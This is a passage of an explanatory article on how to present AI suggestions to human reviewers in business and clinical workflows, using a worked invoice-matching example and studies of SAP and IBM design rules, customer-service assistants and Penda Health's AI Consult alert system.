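# Presenting AI suggestions inside business workflows: interface design for human review

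## What are exceptions, and what does a person do when AI suggests how to resolve one?

Businesses process large numbers of invoices, securities trades and customer requests, and software completes most of them without anyone looking at them. An exception is a case that automatic processing could not complete and that a person must resolve. Until recently, the software usually just flagged such cases. Now an AI model often adds a suggestion, meaning any output that a person may accept, change or reject, such as a value for a field, a draft reply or a payment that needs only a click. The reviewer is the person who decides what happens to the suggestion, and usually has another job, such as accounts clerk or service agent.

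The reviewer is there because the suggestion may be wrong. How the screen presents it affects whether the reviewer finds out.

### How a case becomes an exception

Invoice matching has the simplest sorting rule. Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching* describes two-way matching, in which software checks that the quantity and price on the invoice don't exceed those on the purchase order. Three-way matching also checks that the quantity billed doesn't exceed the quantity on the goods receipt, which the warehouse records when a delivery arrives. Companies set tolerances for each check. Invoices that pass proceed towards payment, while those that fail wait for a person.

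A failed test shows that two records disagree, but not which one is wrong, or whether either is. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes an invoice to a fictional company that has ordered two computers and two wireless mice, among other things. The goods arrive, but a worker in the receiving department is interrupted and doesn't post the receipt, so the computers fail the match. The mice would have failed anyway because the supplier billed 41.00 each against an agreed 40.00, and the company tolerates a difference of only 2%. UVAFinance's *Match Exception Investigation and Correction* (2023), a guide from the University of Virginia's finance office, describes an invoice that lists 24 cards for $50 plus $14.40 for shipping. The invoice and order totals are equal but the quantities differ, so the software raises an exception even though both documents are correct.

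Exceptions are common. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) puts the average exception rate in accounts payable departments at 18.4%. Among the fifth of firms that process invoices most cheaply and quickly, the rate is 47% lower than in the rest. Even without AI, staff can start clearing exceptions by reflex. In many SAP systems, according to Mastering SAP's *Use a Three-Way Invoice Control Assessment to Reduce the Risk of Fraud*, staff unlock blocked invoices mechanically, without resolving the cause of the block.

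In securities markets, the equivalent work happens between a trade and its settlement, when cash and securities change hands. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settles most US share trades, defines an exception as "any transaction that requires user attention to settle successfully", according to WatersTechnology's *DTCC Launches Exception Management Tool*. Most trades settle. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the parties had affirmed 94.80% of eligible trades by 9 p.m. on the trade date, and that fail rates were 2.14% at one subsidiary, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, and 3.01% at another, the Depository Trust Company. Common causes of exceptions are missing allocations (how a large trade is divided among a client's accounts) and faulty standing settlement instructions (the stored details of where and how a firm's trades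 settle). DTCC, which sells software for managing exceptions, estimates that a single one can set off up to 30 emails.

Better suggestions would not fix all of these. AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, separates unmatched fails, where the two sides' instructions did not pair up in time, from matched fails, where the seller typically lacks the securities. A model can propose a corrected account number but cannot supply missing shares. Firms also have less time to resolve exceptions than in accounts payable, and that time is shrinking. On 11 October 2027, the EU will move to settling trades one day after they are made, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sets October 2027 deadline for single day trade settlement shift* (2026). DTCC's *Why I Believe SSIs Are the Most Overlooked Risk to Europe T+1* warns that firms will lose the extra time they now use to find and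 fix errors.

Customer service has no matching rule, so what counts as an exception depends on a judgment about which requests are simple. Microsoft's *Resolve customer problems with an always-on AI agent* describes software that completes simple tasks, escalates complex issues and recommends responses to staff. Salesforce describes much the same division of labour. Both are vendors' pages, so they are good evidence of the intended design but no evidence of how well it works. If the software wrongly treats a request as simple and sends the customer a wrong answer, no exception arises and no reviewer sees the answer.

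### Four kinds of suggestion

The smallest suggestion is a value for one field. In ServiceNow's *Accounts Payable Operations AI agents* (2026), a model reads the work notes on an invoice in exception and predicts which person in the business is responsible for it. A reviewer can confirm the prediction by asking one colleague.

A draft is a longer text, such as a reply to a customer, that the reviewer can edit and send. It may contain eleven correct statements and one wrong one, so a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the whole draft works poorly.

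A ranked list shows several possible solutions in order of estimated likelihood, which suits cases with many near-matches. Microsoft has planned a payables tool that looks for an invoice's purchase order when the invoice has no unique reference. A supplier with repeat orders could easily have several orders that fit. The reviewer then has to compare the candidates and consider that the right one may not be on the list.

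Finally, the model may propose an action that takes effect once the reviewer approves it. SAP's *Dispute Resolution Agent* compares a disputed invoice with the contract and may suggest a credit memo, which reduces what the customer owes. Such a suggestion depends on judgments about what the records show, why they disagree, and what remedy is appropriate. By approving it, the reviewer accepts all three judgments but may see only the proposed remedy.

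### The invoice for 100 units

Suppose a company orders 100 units at €20 each, but the goods receipt shows only 90. The supplier's invoice bills €2,000, the price of all 100, so it fails the three-way match and goes to a clerk's queue. Next to the invoice, the AI suggests paying €1,800 and asking the supplier for a credit note, a document that cancels the remaining €200.

The arithmetic is right and matches every record on the page. But the other ten units came in a second delivery. The warehouse filed that receipt under another reference, and the model missed it. The company has all 100 units and owes €2,000.

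This kind of choice is ordinary. SAP's *Quantity Variance* explains that when an invoice lists more units than the posted receipts, the system expects further goods receipts or credit memos. Either could close the gap on the 100-unit invoice, but nothing on the clerk's page shows which is correct. The suggestion includes only one of the two and presents it as a finished action.

The €1,800 fits what's on the page, so a clerk who checks only there won't find the mistake. The clerk has to search the supplier's other receipts or ring the warehouse, and the time and effort this takes is the verification cost. If the clerk skips this check, the supplier is underpaid by €200 and asked for a credit note it has no reason to issue, and somebody has to reopen the case.

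### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is accepting a suggestion that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, gives essentially these definitions. If the last ten units in the example had never arrived, the same suggestion would be right. Adding this case lets the example cover all four combinations: accepting or rejecting a suggestion that is right or wrong.

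| | Clerk accepts: pays €1,800 | Clerk rejects: pays €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right (ten units never came; the company owes €1,800) | Correct payment | Underreliance: pays €200 too much |
| Suggestion wrong (ten units came under another reference; the company owes €2,000) | Overreliance: pays €200 too little | Correct payment |

The clerk sees the same page in both rows. Someone who accepts every suggestion without checking will always be right in the top row and always wrong in the bottom one. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, which is harder to measure than how often they accept. Rejecting a suggestion doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a clerk may reject the €1,800 and then hold the invoice for a month. Of the 22 experimental studies behind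 these terms, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and people who match invoices for a living may behave differently.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The clerk shows this bias if they have an email from the warehouse saying "all 100 now in" but still approve €1,800 because they assume the system has taken everything into account. The same tendency can make a person miss problems that the software fails to flag. A clerk who never sees the email and has no reason to suspect it exists has also overrelied on the suggestion, but automation bias may have had little to do with it.

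Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. It does not depend on trust in the AI, since a figure pencilled in by a colleague could have the same effect. After reading "€1,800", the clerk starts from 90 units and looks for a reason ten are missing. If the clerk had started with only the order and the invoice, the natural question might have been where the ten units went.

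Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, is a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that a person would accept from a human adviser. It often develops after the person sees the algorithm make a mistake. A clerk misled by one hidden receipt may start paying every such invoice in full, even when the goods really are missing. Not all experiments find this aversion, and in some, people prefer the algorithm's advice to a human's. Rejecting a suggestion is also not always a sign of aversion. Herrmann and Nolte, in *A framework to promote process recommendations through organizational practices*, cite studies in which workers understood a system's recommendations but did not follow them, and look for the reasons in policies, supervisors and conflicting information from other systems.

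### Earlier work on people and automation

The reviewer's position resembles that of an operator in an automated plant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought about support. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the rest harder. People who run a process by hand have a mental picture of its current state, and some arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who steps in only when things go wrong has no such picture. Similarly, if software has handled a supplier's last forty invoices, the clerk with the 100-unit invoice may not know that the supplier tends to split its deliveries.

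Bainbridge did not expect computer advice to solve the problem. People who follow advice act more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. If a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, it is hard to see on what basis a human could approve the result, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats the argument about skill, saying that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking for. Checking adds work in an office too, but a clerk has more time to investigate, because an invoice can usually wait an hour while a plant operator may have only seconds.

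By the late 1990s, researchers were arguing over whether software should act on a user's behalf or just give the user better tools. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining the two and described LookOut, a test system that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

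Expected utility determines whether the software should act or hold back. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Let B be the gain over doing nothing when the software acts and the user wants the service, and C the loss when it acts and the user does not. Acting is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C more than holding back, so the software should act only when p exceeds C / (B + C). If the loss from an unwanted action is three times the gain from a wanted one, the threshold is 75%.

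Horvitz's twelve principles build on this calculation. Automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand. It should allow for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh benefits against drawbacks, act at a suitable time, and ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption. Users need quick ways to start it, stop it and refine its results, and poor guesses should cause them little trouble. When uncertain, the software should do less but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not identify a day and time, it opened the relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. The three remaining principles are that the software should be polite, remember recent interactions and keep learning.

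The clerk's goal for the 100-unit invoice is clear, and the uncertainty is about ten of the units. The formula still works if p stands for the probability that the suggestion is right, but errors are harder to spot here than in LookOut. A LookOut user had the email open and could see at a glance that Tuesday should have been Thursday, whereas €1,800 looks correct even if it is wrong. "Doing less" would help. The page could state that ten units have no receipt under this order and offer a search of the supplier's other deliveries, without proposing a payment.

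A similar choice appears in research on business processes. Prescriptive process monitoring software follows a case as it runs and recommends a change when the case seems likely to end badly. Herrmann and Nolte divide the methods into two groups. One group raises an alarm, for instance when a case has taken too long, and leaves the response to the worker. The other compares the case with past ones and proposes a specific next step.

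Herrmann and Nolte's material comes from eight years of consulting for a health insurer, whose service staff handle refund requests. One of their six situations concerns workout sessions at a fitness centre that the insurer has not yet recognised; staff should put the claim on hold instead of rejecting it. In another, staff should not reject a claim if the likely appeal would cost more to handle than the refund. Managers and staff in the workshops considered these measures reasonable but worried about persuading workers to carry them out. The project tested no AI recommendations, so it provides little evidence of how people treat a model's output. It also began with advice that nobody disputed, so it made sense to want workers to comply, whereas a clerk would be right to ignore the advice on the 100-unit invoice. Herrmann and Nolte's framework does allow for this, since workers can reject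 or modify a recommendation, or see only an alarm at first and form their own idea before the system's proposal appears.

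## Where on the page should a suggestion appear?

A suggestion to pay €1,800 can appear in the amount field, under the message about the failed match, or in a side panel. The placement changes what information surrounds it and how much a clerk must search to find the second delivery.

| Placement | What the reviewer sees at once | What the reviewer must fetch | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the field | The value and the rest of the form | The records behind the value, and usually the reason for it | A single value from a known list |
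| Beside the exception | The failed check, the figures that disagree and the suggestion | Records outside the check, such as receipts under other references | One simple fix, or a statement of what is missing |
| Block of proposed solutions | Several remedies and the buttons that carry them out | The evidence for each remedy, unless the block includes it | Ranked lists and proposed actions |
| Side panel | The suggestion and whatever part of the case still fits on the screen | Records that the panel covers, and the line each statement refers to | Drafts and summaries |
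| Separate chat or queue | A conversation, or a list of suggestions | The case itself | Questions with one answer, or suggestions that a reviewer can check from a single row |

SAP and IBM both publish detailed design rules for adding AI suggestions to business software, but neither company includes a test of whether following the rules helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

### Inside the field

The guidelines for Fiori, SAP's design system for business software, set out four steps that a form has to support. The user needs to *detect* which values the system suggested, have it *explain* why, *compare* a suggestion with anything a person has already entered, and *act* by accepting or rejecting it. A form that shows a suggested cost centre in the same type as the other fields fails at the first step, because the clerk has no particular reason to check it. The compare step covers only conflicts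 between a suggestion and a person's entry, so it doesn't cover the 100-unit invoice, where the model's figure conflicts with a warehouse receipt that nobody has typed into the form.

Under SAP's "Human First" principle, human input always takes priority over machine input when the two conflict. Software may fill an empty field but may not overwrite what a user has typed unless the user agrees. Once the user actively approves a suggestion, it counts as the user's own input. This protects a clerk's corrections, but it also means that a value the clerk approved without checking has the same standing as one the clerk typed.

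SAP has changed what it counts as approval. In an older guideline, *Recommendations*, blue highlighting marked the suggested values, and users rejected one by starting to edit it. Submitting the form approved any suggestions they left unchanged, so a clerk could approve a value without looking at it.

In the current design described in SAP's *AI Input Assistance*, the suggested value appears in the field as placeholder text and becomes an entry only when the user accepts it. Clicking the field opens a dropdown with a message at the top announcing the AI recommendations. The recommended values come first, under "Recommendations", and the remaining options follow under "Other". Once the user picks a value, the field returns to its normal appearance. If the user saves the form with suggestions still open, a dialog lets them accept or reject all of them at once.

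This design suits values that come from a known list. SAP doesn't offer it for fields that take several values, for custom fields, or for most fields without a lookup of valid entries, and advises against it where the user's intent is unpredictable. The name of the colleague responsible for an invoice might therefore qualify, but a payment amount such as €1,800 would not, because amounts normally have no such lookup. Rejections are also temporary. If a clerk rejects a name and leaves the field empty, the software may suggest that name again, but only after someone saves, closes and reopens the record.

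In IBM's Carbon design system, the *AI label* puts a small "AI" icon at the right-hand end of a field that a model has filled. If the user overwrites the value, a "revert to AI" button replaces the icon and can restore the model's value, whereas SAP withholds a rejected suggestion for the rest of the session. Carbon's button helps someone who has deleted a value by accident or wants another look at what the model proposed. But if a clerk changed a figure after phoning the warehouse, a stray click could undo the correction.

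### Beside the exception or in a block of solutions

A suggestion can appear beside the failed check, for instance under a line showing 100 units billed and 90 received, so the clerk can see at once which problem it addresses. But the model used these same records, so showing them beside the suggestion makes the €1,800 look more reliable without testing it. This placement works better for the more modest suggestion that ten units have no receipt under this order.

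When a problem has several plausible remedies, SAP's guidelines group them in a recommendation block, for example in invoice matching. Each item needs at least a short, meaningful title that links to an action. Designers can add a description, a dedicated button and a preview of the result. If users need the preview, it must have a separate control from the action, so that a clerk can look at a credit note request without sending it.

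The block's header names the set of solutions and may also explain the model or let users give feedback. SAP recommends highlighting only the preferred item, placing it at the top and explaining the ranking. Designers should leave out scores unless they matter to the decision, and ask users whether a confidence level would help.

For the 100-unit invoice, the block could list "Find the missing receipt" as well as "Pay €1,800 and request a credit note". The clerk would then see that the gap has two possible causes. Highlighting one suggestion would partly undo this, because it could still anchor the clerk's judgment. If the records on the page don't show which cause is correct, there is no good basis for highlighting either suggestion.

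SAP's guidelines also recommend that designers be able to hide the block when there are no recommendations, because "in most cases, silence is golden". Users should still be able to complete the task by hand, or at least learn about possible workarounds. Hiding the block spares clerks from reading weak guesses. On an exception page, though, only the suggestion should disappear. If the failed check were hidden too, the clerk could think the invoice was clean.

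### Labels and explanations

Both companies want a visible mark on anything a model has produced. IBM positions its label according to how much of the content came from AI. In a table, the label goes at the top right if the model produced the whole table, in the header for a single column, at the far left for a single row, and next to the text for a single cell. This would be useful on an invoice where the warehouse supplied the quantities and a model supplied only the reason for the mismatch.

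Clicking the label opens a popover, a small box with a summary of the explanation and room for supporting details and further resources. Carbon Design System's *Carbon for AI* tells designers to minimise distractions and show explanations only when users need or ask for them. The popover saves space, but users can't see its contents until they click.

People may not realise that they can open collapsed content. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a test in which 12 people used an AI tool for health questions. One layout put the answers in a right-hand column, either expanded or collapsed behind a button with a short summary. All the participants preferred the expanded version, and some hadn't noticed at first that they could open the collapsed answers. Six preferred the separate column, while four wanted everything in one column. The test is far too small to settle the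 layout of an invoice page, but it gives a reason not to hide a record that could change the decision. A general explanation of how the model works can stay collapsed behind a label.

SAP's *AI Notice Base Concept* ties labelling to the consequences of a mistake. For low-stakes decisions, one notice for the whole page is enough, and it may be temporary. For high-stakes decisions, the label must appear with the result. Highlighting also lasts longer as the stakes rise. On complex, low-stakes tasks, it appears and then fades. On simple, high-stakes tasks, it stays on unless the user switches it off, and on complex, high-stakes tasks, it is permanent.

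SAP judges the stakes partly by how easily someone can correct a failure. A suggested payment that is €200 too low would probably rank low, since the company can pay the rest the following week. A suggested change to the supplier's bank account would rank high, because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Both suggestions could appear on the same page, but SAP requires a separate assessment for each decision.

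SAP wants the AI notice to stay with riskier content as it passes between users and applications, and makes everyone who uses the content responsible for checking it. Without the notice, a manager approving a payment would see only an amount that a clerk had apparently entered. In mobile apps, SAP's *AI Notice* puts a notice under each field with AI content and adds a page banner when there are more than three such fields. All these labels identify where a value came from, which may prompt reviewers to check it, but they don't supply anything to check it against.

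### In a side panel

A side panel can open by itself or wait until the reviewer asks for it. Older evidence from medicine suggests the choice matters a great deal. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. The systems in these trials, some of them on paper, gave advice about individual patients, and 68% of them significantly improved practice. The interventions succeeded 75% of the time when the advice reached clinicians automatically, but never when clinicians had to seek it out.

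Other features were also associated with success. Systems built into the screens clinicians used for records or orders had a success rate 37 percentage points higher than stand-alone systems. Systems that recommended an action had a rate 35 points higher than those that only assessed the patient. Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that a system should minimise the effort of receiving advice and acting on it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has since changed its AI adviser to run checks automatically instead of at the press of a button.

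A later analysis, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, contradicts part of this. It covered 162 randomised trials and found that advice inside record-keeping or order-entry screens had about 63% lower odds of being effective (odds ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.80). The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both come from comparing different systems across trials, and those systems may have differed in more than where the advice appeared. Automatic delivery also doesn't depend on screen position, since advice can arrive automatically on a printed sheet. The case for delivering advice automatically therefore looks stronger than the case for putting it in any particular place on the page. Neither review measured how often clinicians caught wrong advice.

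Clinicians ignore much of the advice they get. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) put average uptake at 34.2% in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, as quoted by Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, so the true average could be quite different.

In customer service, panels usually hold drafts. Oracle's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes a panel that summarizes a recommended resolution for service staff and has a button that opens an email for them to review and send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a GPT-based assistant that made suggestions to agents providing technical support to businesses. According to a summary in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the assistant helped agents resolve more problems per hour, with larger gains for less skilled and less experienced agents. Average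 customer satisfaction and resolution rates changed little. The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023).

Ni and colleagues ran an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with 5,940 service agents who had less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had an extra message box that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. They could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. Access to the box cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of chats by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change significantly.

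The averages don't show that access to the box worsened results for the best agents. Among the fifth of agents with the highest earlier ratings, access lowered ratings by 0.283 points and raised repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suspect that these agents began switching between customers more often, which delayed their replies.

Agents can easily ignore suggestions shown in a separate box. They used them in 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of agents never used them. When agents used a suggestion, they sent it unedited about three times as often as they edited it. They were only slightly less likely to use a suggestion when its diagnosis didn't match the category they finally recorded. The top-rated agents used 19.7% of matching suggestions and 15.5% of mismatched ones, while the lowest-rated agents used 40.4% and 37.0%. A mismatch is only a rough sign of error, since the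 agent's category may be wrong or may have been influenced by the suggestion. But the small gaps give little reason to think that agents were screening out bad diagnoses. Both customer-service studies compared having suggestions with not having them, so we can't tell from them whether another position would have worked better.

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) compares a chat panel at the side with notes anchored to passages the reader selects. Twenty-six people read texts of about 500 words and put questions to an AI model, using the chat panel for one text and anchored notes for another. They took a comprehension test two hours later. Comprehension, reading time and workload did not differ significantly between the two designs, but 17 of the 26 participants ranked the anchored notes first. The notes also made it easier to refer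 to the text. In the notes, 37% of prompts used words such as "this" or "it" to refer to something in the text, while only 22% of chat prompts used such words, mostly to refer back to an earlier prompt.

The experiment had so few readers that it could easily have missed a modest difference in comprehension. The participants had also asked for the model's answers and weren't looking for errors in them. The result about pointing is probably the most useful one for invoices, because a suggestion anchored to the quantity line, unlike one in a panel, doesn't need to identify the line it refers to.

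In a second experiment, 30 other readers either selected passages to summarise or let the model select them. The model tended to select passages near the beginning of the text, and 23 of the 30 readers preferred to select passages themselves. This is a reason to attach suggestions to particular records by rule instead of letting a model place them.

### In a separate chat or queue

A chat can answer almost any question about a case, but it shows the answers one after another. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested how this affected 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. Some used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the others used a dashboard of charts and filters without AI. Both tools drew on the same simulated factory data, and everyone did three tasks in order of difficulty.

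| | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest task: time | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Easiest task: accuracy | 93% | 86% |
| Hardest task: time | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |
| Hardest task: accuracy | 47% | 50% |

Chat users were clearly faster at the easiest task, finding the day with the lowest consumption. Their lead in accuracy is less certain, because Figliè and colleagues give a confidence interval that excludes zero but elsewhere call the gap non-significant. On the hardest task, where managers had to combine more information, neither difference was statistically reliable. Managers found the chat less demanding overall, though this advantage also shrank after the first task.

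Figliè and colleagues think harder tasks favour a display that keeps several pieces of information visible together, because chat users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. This is plausible, and a better model would not remove the problem, although it might well answer the hard questions more accurately. But the experiment didn't test that explanation separately, and because the tasks came in a fixed order, practice with the dashboard could account for some of the change. The dashboard also made no suggestions, so the results concern how people find and combine information and don't show whether they accept a wrong answer.

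Chat has another drawback when the reviewer doesn't know what is missing. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had people search a catalogue of several thousand live events using filters, a chat or both. Results were worst with chat alone. Without a menu, people based their queries on what they assumed the catalogue contained. They also put their effort into writing prompts instead of examining the results, and often picked one of the first suggestions. A chatbot might quickly find the second receipt if the clerk asked about other deliveries, but a clerk who assumes that the order came in one delivery has no reason to ask.

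In a queue of suggestions, the clerk sees many cases but very little of each. A row that reads "Pay €1,800, request credit note for €200" shows the model's conclusion but none of the records. Approving from the list makes sense only when the row shows enough to check the suggestion, such as a misspelt supplier name next to the registered one. Otherwise, the row should open the case.

### Laying out the invoice page

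The experiments with readers, service agents and managers tested other kinds of page, so this layout for the 100-unit invoice is a proposal. The exception appears first, in one sentence: "The supplier billed 100 units, and this order has receipts for 90." The records appear side by side directly below it.

| | Order | Receipt under this order | Receipt under another reference | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
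| Units | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Value at €20 each | €2,000 | €1,800 | €200 | €2,000 |

The suggestion goes under the table, with an AI label and a line stating which receipts the model counted. Below that, the clerk can choose to link the second receipt and pay €2,000, pay €1,800 and request a credit note, or hold the invoice and ask the warehouse. The page highlights none of these options, and the amount field stays empty until the clerk chooses one. A side panel can hold a draft message to the supplier or a chat for further questions, as long as it doesn't cover the receipts.

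Both receipts must be visible because the first one alone supports the wrong payment. With the second receipt in the next column, the clerk can add 90 and 10 and see that the suggestion is probably wrong. Instead of searching or making a phone call, the clerk only has to do this sum and check that the second delivery belongs to this order. Putting the second receipt behind a tab would lose most of this benefit, since only a clerk who already doubted the suggestion would open the tab.

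A page that displayed only the model's sources would omit that receipt, because the model missed it. The software therefore needs a separate search for receipts from the same supplier, for the same item, that nobody has matched to an invoice. This search could return dozens of receipts for a busy supplier, so the page might show the closest in date and quantity, along with the number of others.

If the search finds nothing, the page should show what was searched, for example "no other unmatched receipts from this supplier since 1 March". An empty result makes a misfiled receipt less likely but doesn't rule out a delivery that the warehouse never recorded, as happened with the computers in Microsoft's example. Such a delivery won't appear in the records however they are arranged, so the page should also show whom to call at the warehouse.

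## When should a suggestion appear, and when may it interrupt?

A correct suggestion can come too late to be useful, and getting it to the reviewer in time may mean interrupting them. If a clerk learns about the second delivery only after approving €1,800 and writing to the supplier, someone has to reverse the approval and correct the message. Had the clerk known before choosing a payment, they could have paid €2,000 with nothing to undo.

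The best-documented attempt to solve this problem is AI Consult, an AI adviser that checks the notes clinicians type during visits at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and points out possible mistakes. Its main users are clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients themselves after three years of study and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda designed the tool, including what went wrong. AI Consult now comments on what the clinician has already typed, whereas the clerk with the 100-unit invoice sees the suggested €1,800 before entering anything.

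### Waiting for the clinician to ask

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, chose the kind of feedback they wanted and read the model's reply. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Over those eight months, use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Korom and colleagues give a higher figure of about 60%, which probably describes a late stage or the more enthusiastic clinics.

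In interviews, some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they saved the tool for complex or unclear cases and might not press the button if a case looked familiar. That saves time, but a clinician who doesn't notice a mistake in a familiar-looking case won't know to ask for help.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had requested the tool's most detailed feedback. Even though they had asked for it, the clinicians changed nothing after reading the feedback in 62% of these consultations. The panel judged 7.8% of the replies to contain a potentially harmful recommendation, while Penda's own audit of 100 replies had found none unsafe. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

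Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The comparison is uneven, so the gap doesn't establish that clinicians prefer bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues audited the most serious cases, they found mostly omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Such advice reaches the final record if the clinician does nothing, whereas good advice usually requires a change.

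### Choosing the trigger

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, which seemed a natural break in the visit. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

After several attempts, Penda settled on a trigger that programmers call "focus out". When a clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves elsewhere, the software sends the record so far to the model. The important fields are the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The software can flag a mistake in the diagnosis before the clinician prescribes anything. On an invoice page, the equivalent moment is after the clerk enters an amount but before they release the payment.

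Engineers found a fault in the trigger during testing. If a red pop-up about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model could then return another red alert about what was missing, and acknowledging that alert could repeat the cycle. The engineers fixed this by no longer treating acknowledgements as triggers. An invoice page could have the same fault if dismissing a warning made the software check a half-typed amount such as "€18".

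During the first month of real use, Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic and saw that feedback was also arriving too slowly, partly because the model took longer to respond when many requests came in at once. The engineers reworked the software and cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o partly because it considered fast feedback more important than the better answers a slower reasoning model might give on hard cases.

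Fast feedback doesn't help if the reviewer fills in the record after the work is done. Some of Penda's clinicians wrote up their visits later, so a patient might have gone to collect the medicines before the model received the prescription. Penda coached them to type during the visit. A company would face the same problem if clerks agreed a payment with the supplier by phone and entered it afterwards.

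Hospital alerts can also come too early. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, reports that staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for some other purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder for physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines. The reminder appears if a physician opens the process before the pharmacists have done their part. It may be correct, but the physician has to wait for the pharmacists before acting on it.

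### Green, yellow and red

AI Consult sorts its feedback into three levels. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they do not have to change anything.

An early design had only the red pop-ups, so there was no way to flag a moderate problem without stopping the clinician. When nothing appeared, clinicians couldn't tell whether the model had found no problem or was still working, so they waited in case an alert was coming. The green tick showed them that the check had finished. When a check takes time, SAP's advice that silence is usually golden therefore applies only if reviewers can tell that the check is over.

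Users can also take a tick to mean that the work is correct, which is a much stronger claim. Korom and colleagues had physicians rate a sample of visits for errors, then compared those ratings with the last colour the model gave each part of the visit.

| Model's last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
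| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours separate riskier visits from safer ones, but physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended on green. The colour had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests. The physicians often disagreed with one another, so these percentages are rough. Even so, an invoice page would do better to show "Check finished: no conflict in the receipts searched" than a tick alone.

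Penda set the thresholds between colours mostly by writing instructions and examples for the model. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always had to trigger red, because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. Missing details of the patient's history triggered red too often at first. The requests were reasonable, but to meet them all, Penda's clinicians would have had to change drastically how they take notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. A similar alert in accounts payable might flag a missing goods receipt on a cleaning contract. Even a more accurate model may raise such alerts unless someone tells it how the organisation works.

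### Coaching and the "left in red" rate

Showing clinicians the alerts made little difference at first. Penda tracked this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the model rechecks the record and usually returns yellow or green. The rate could be high because clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or disagreed with them.

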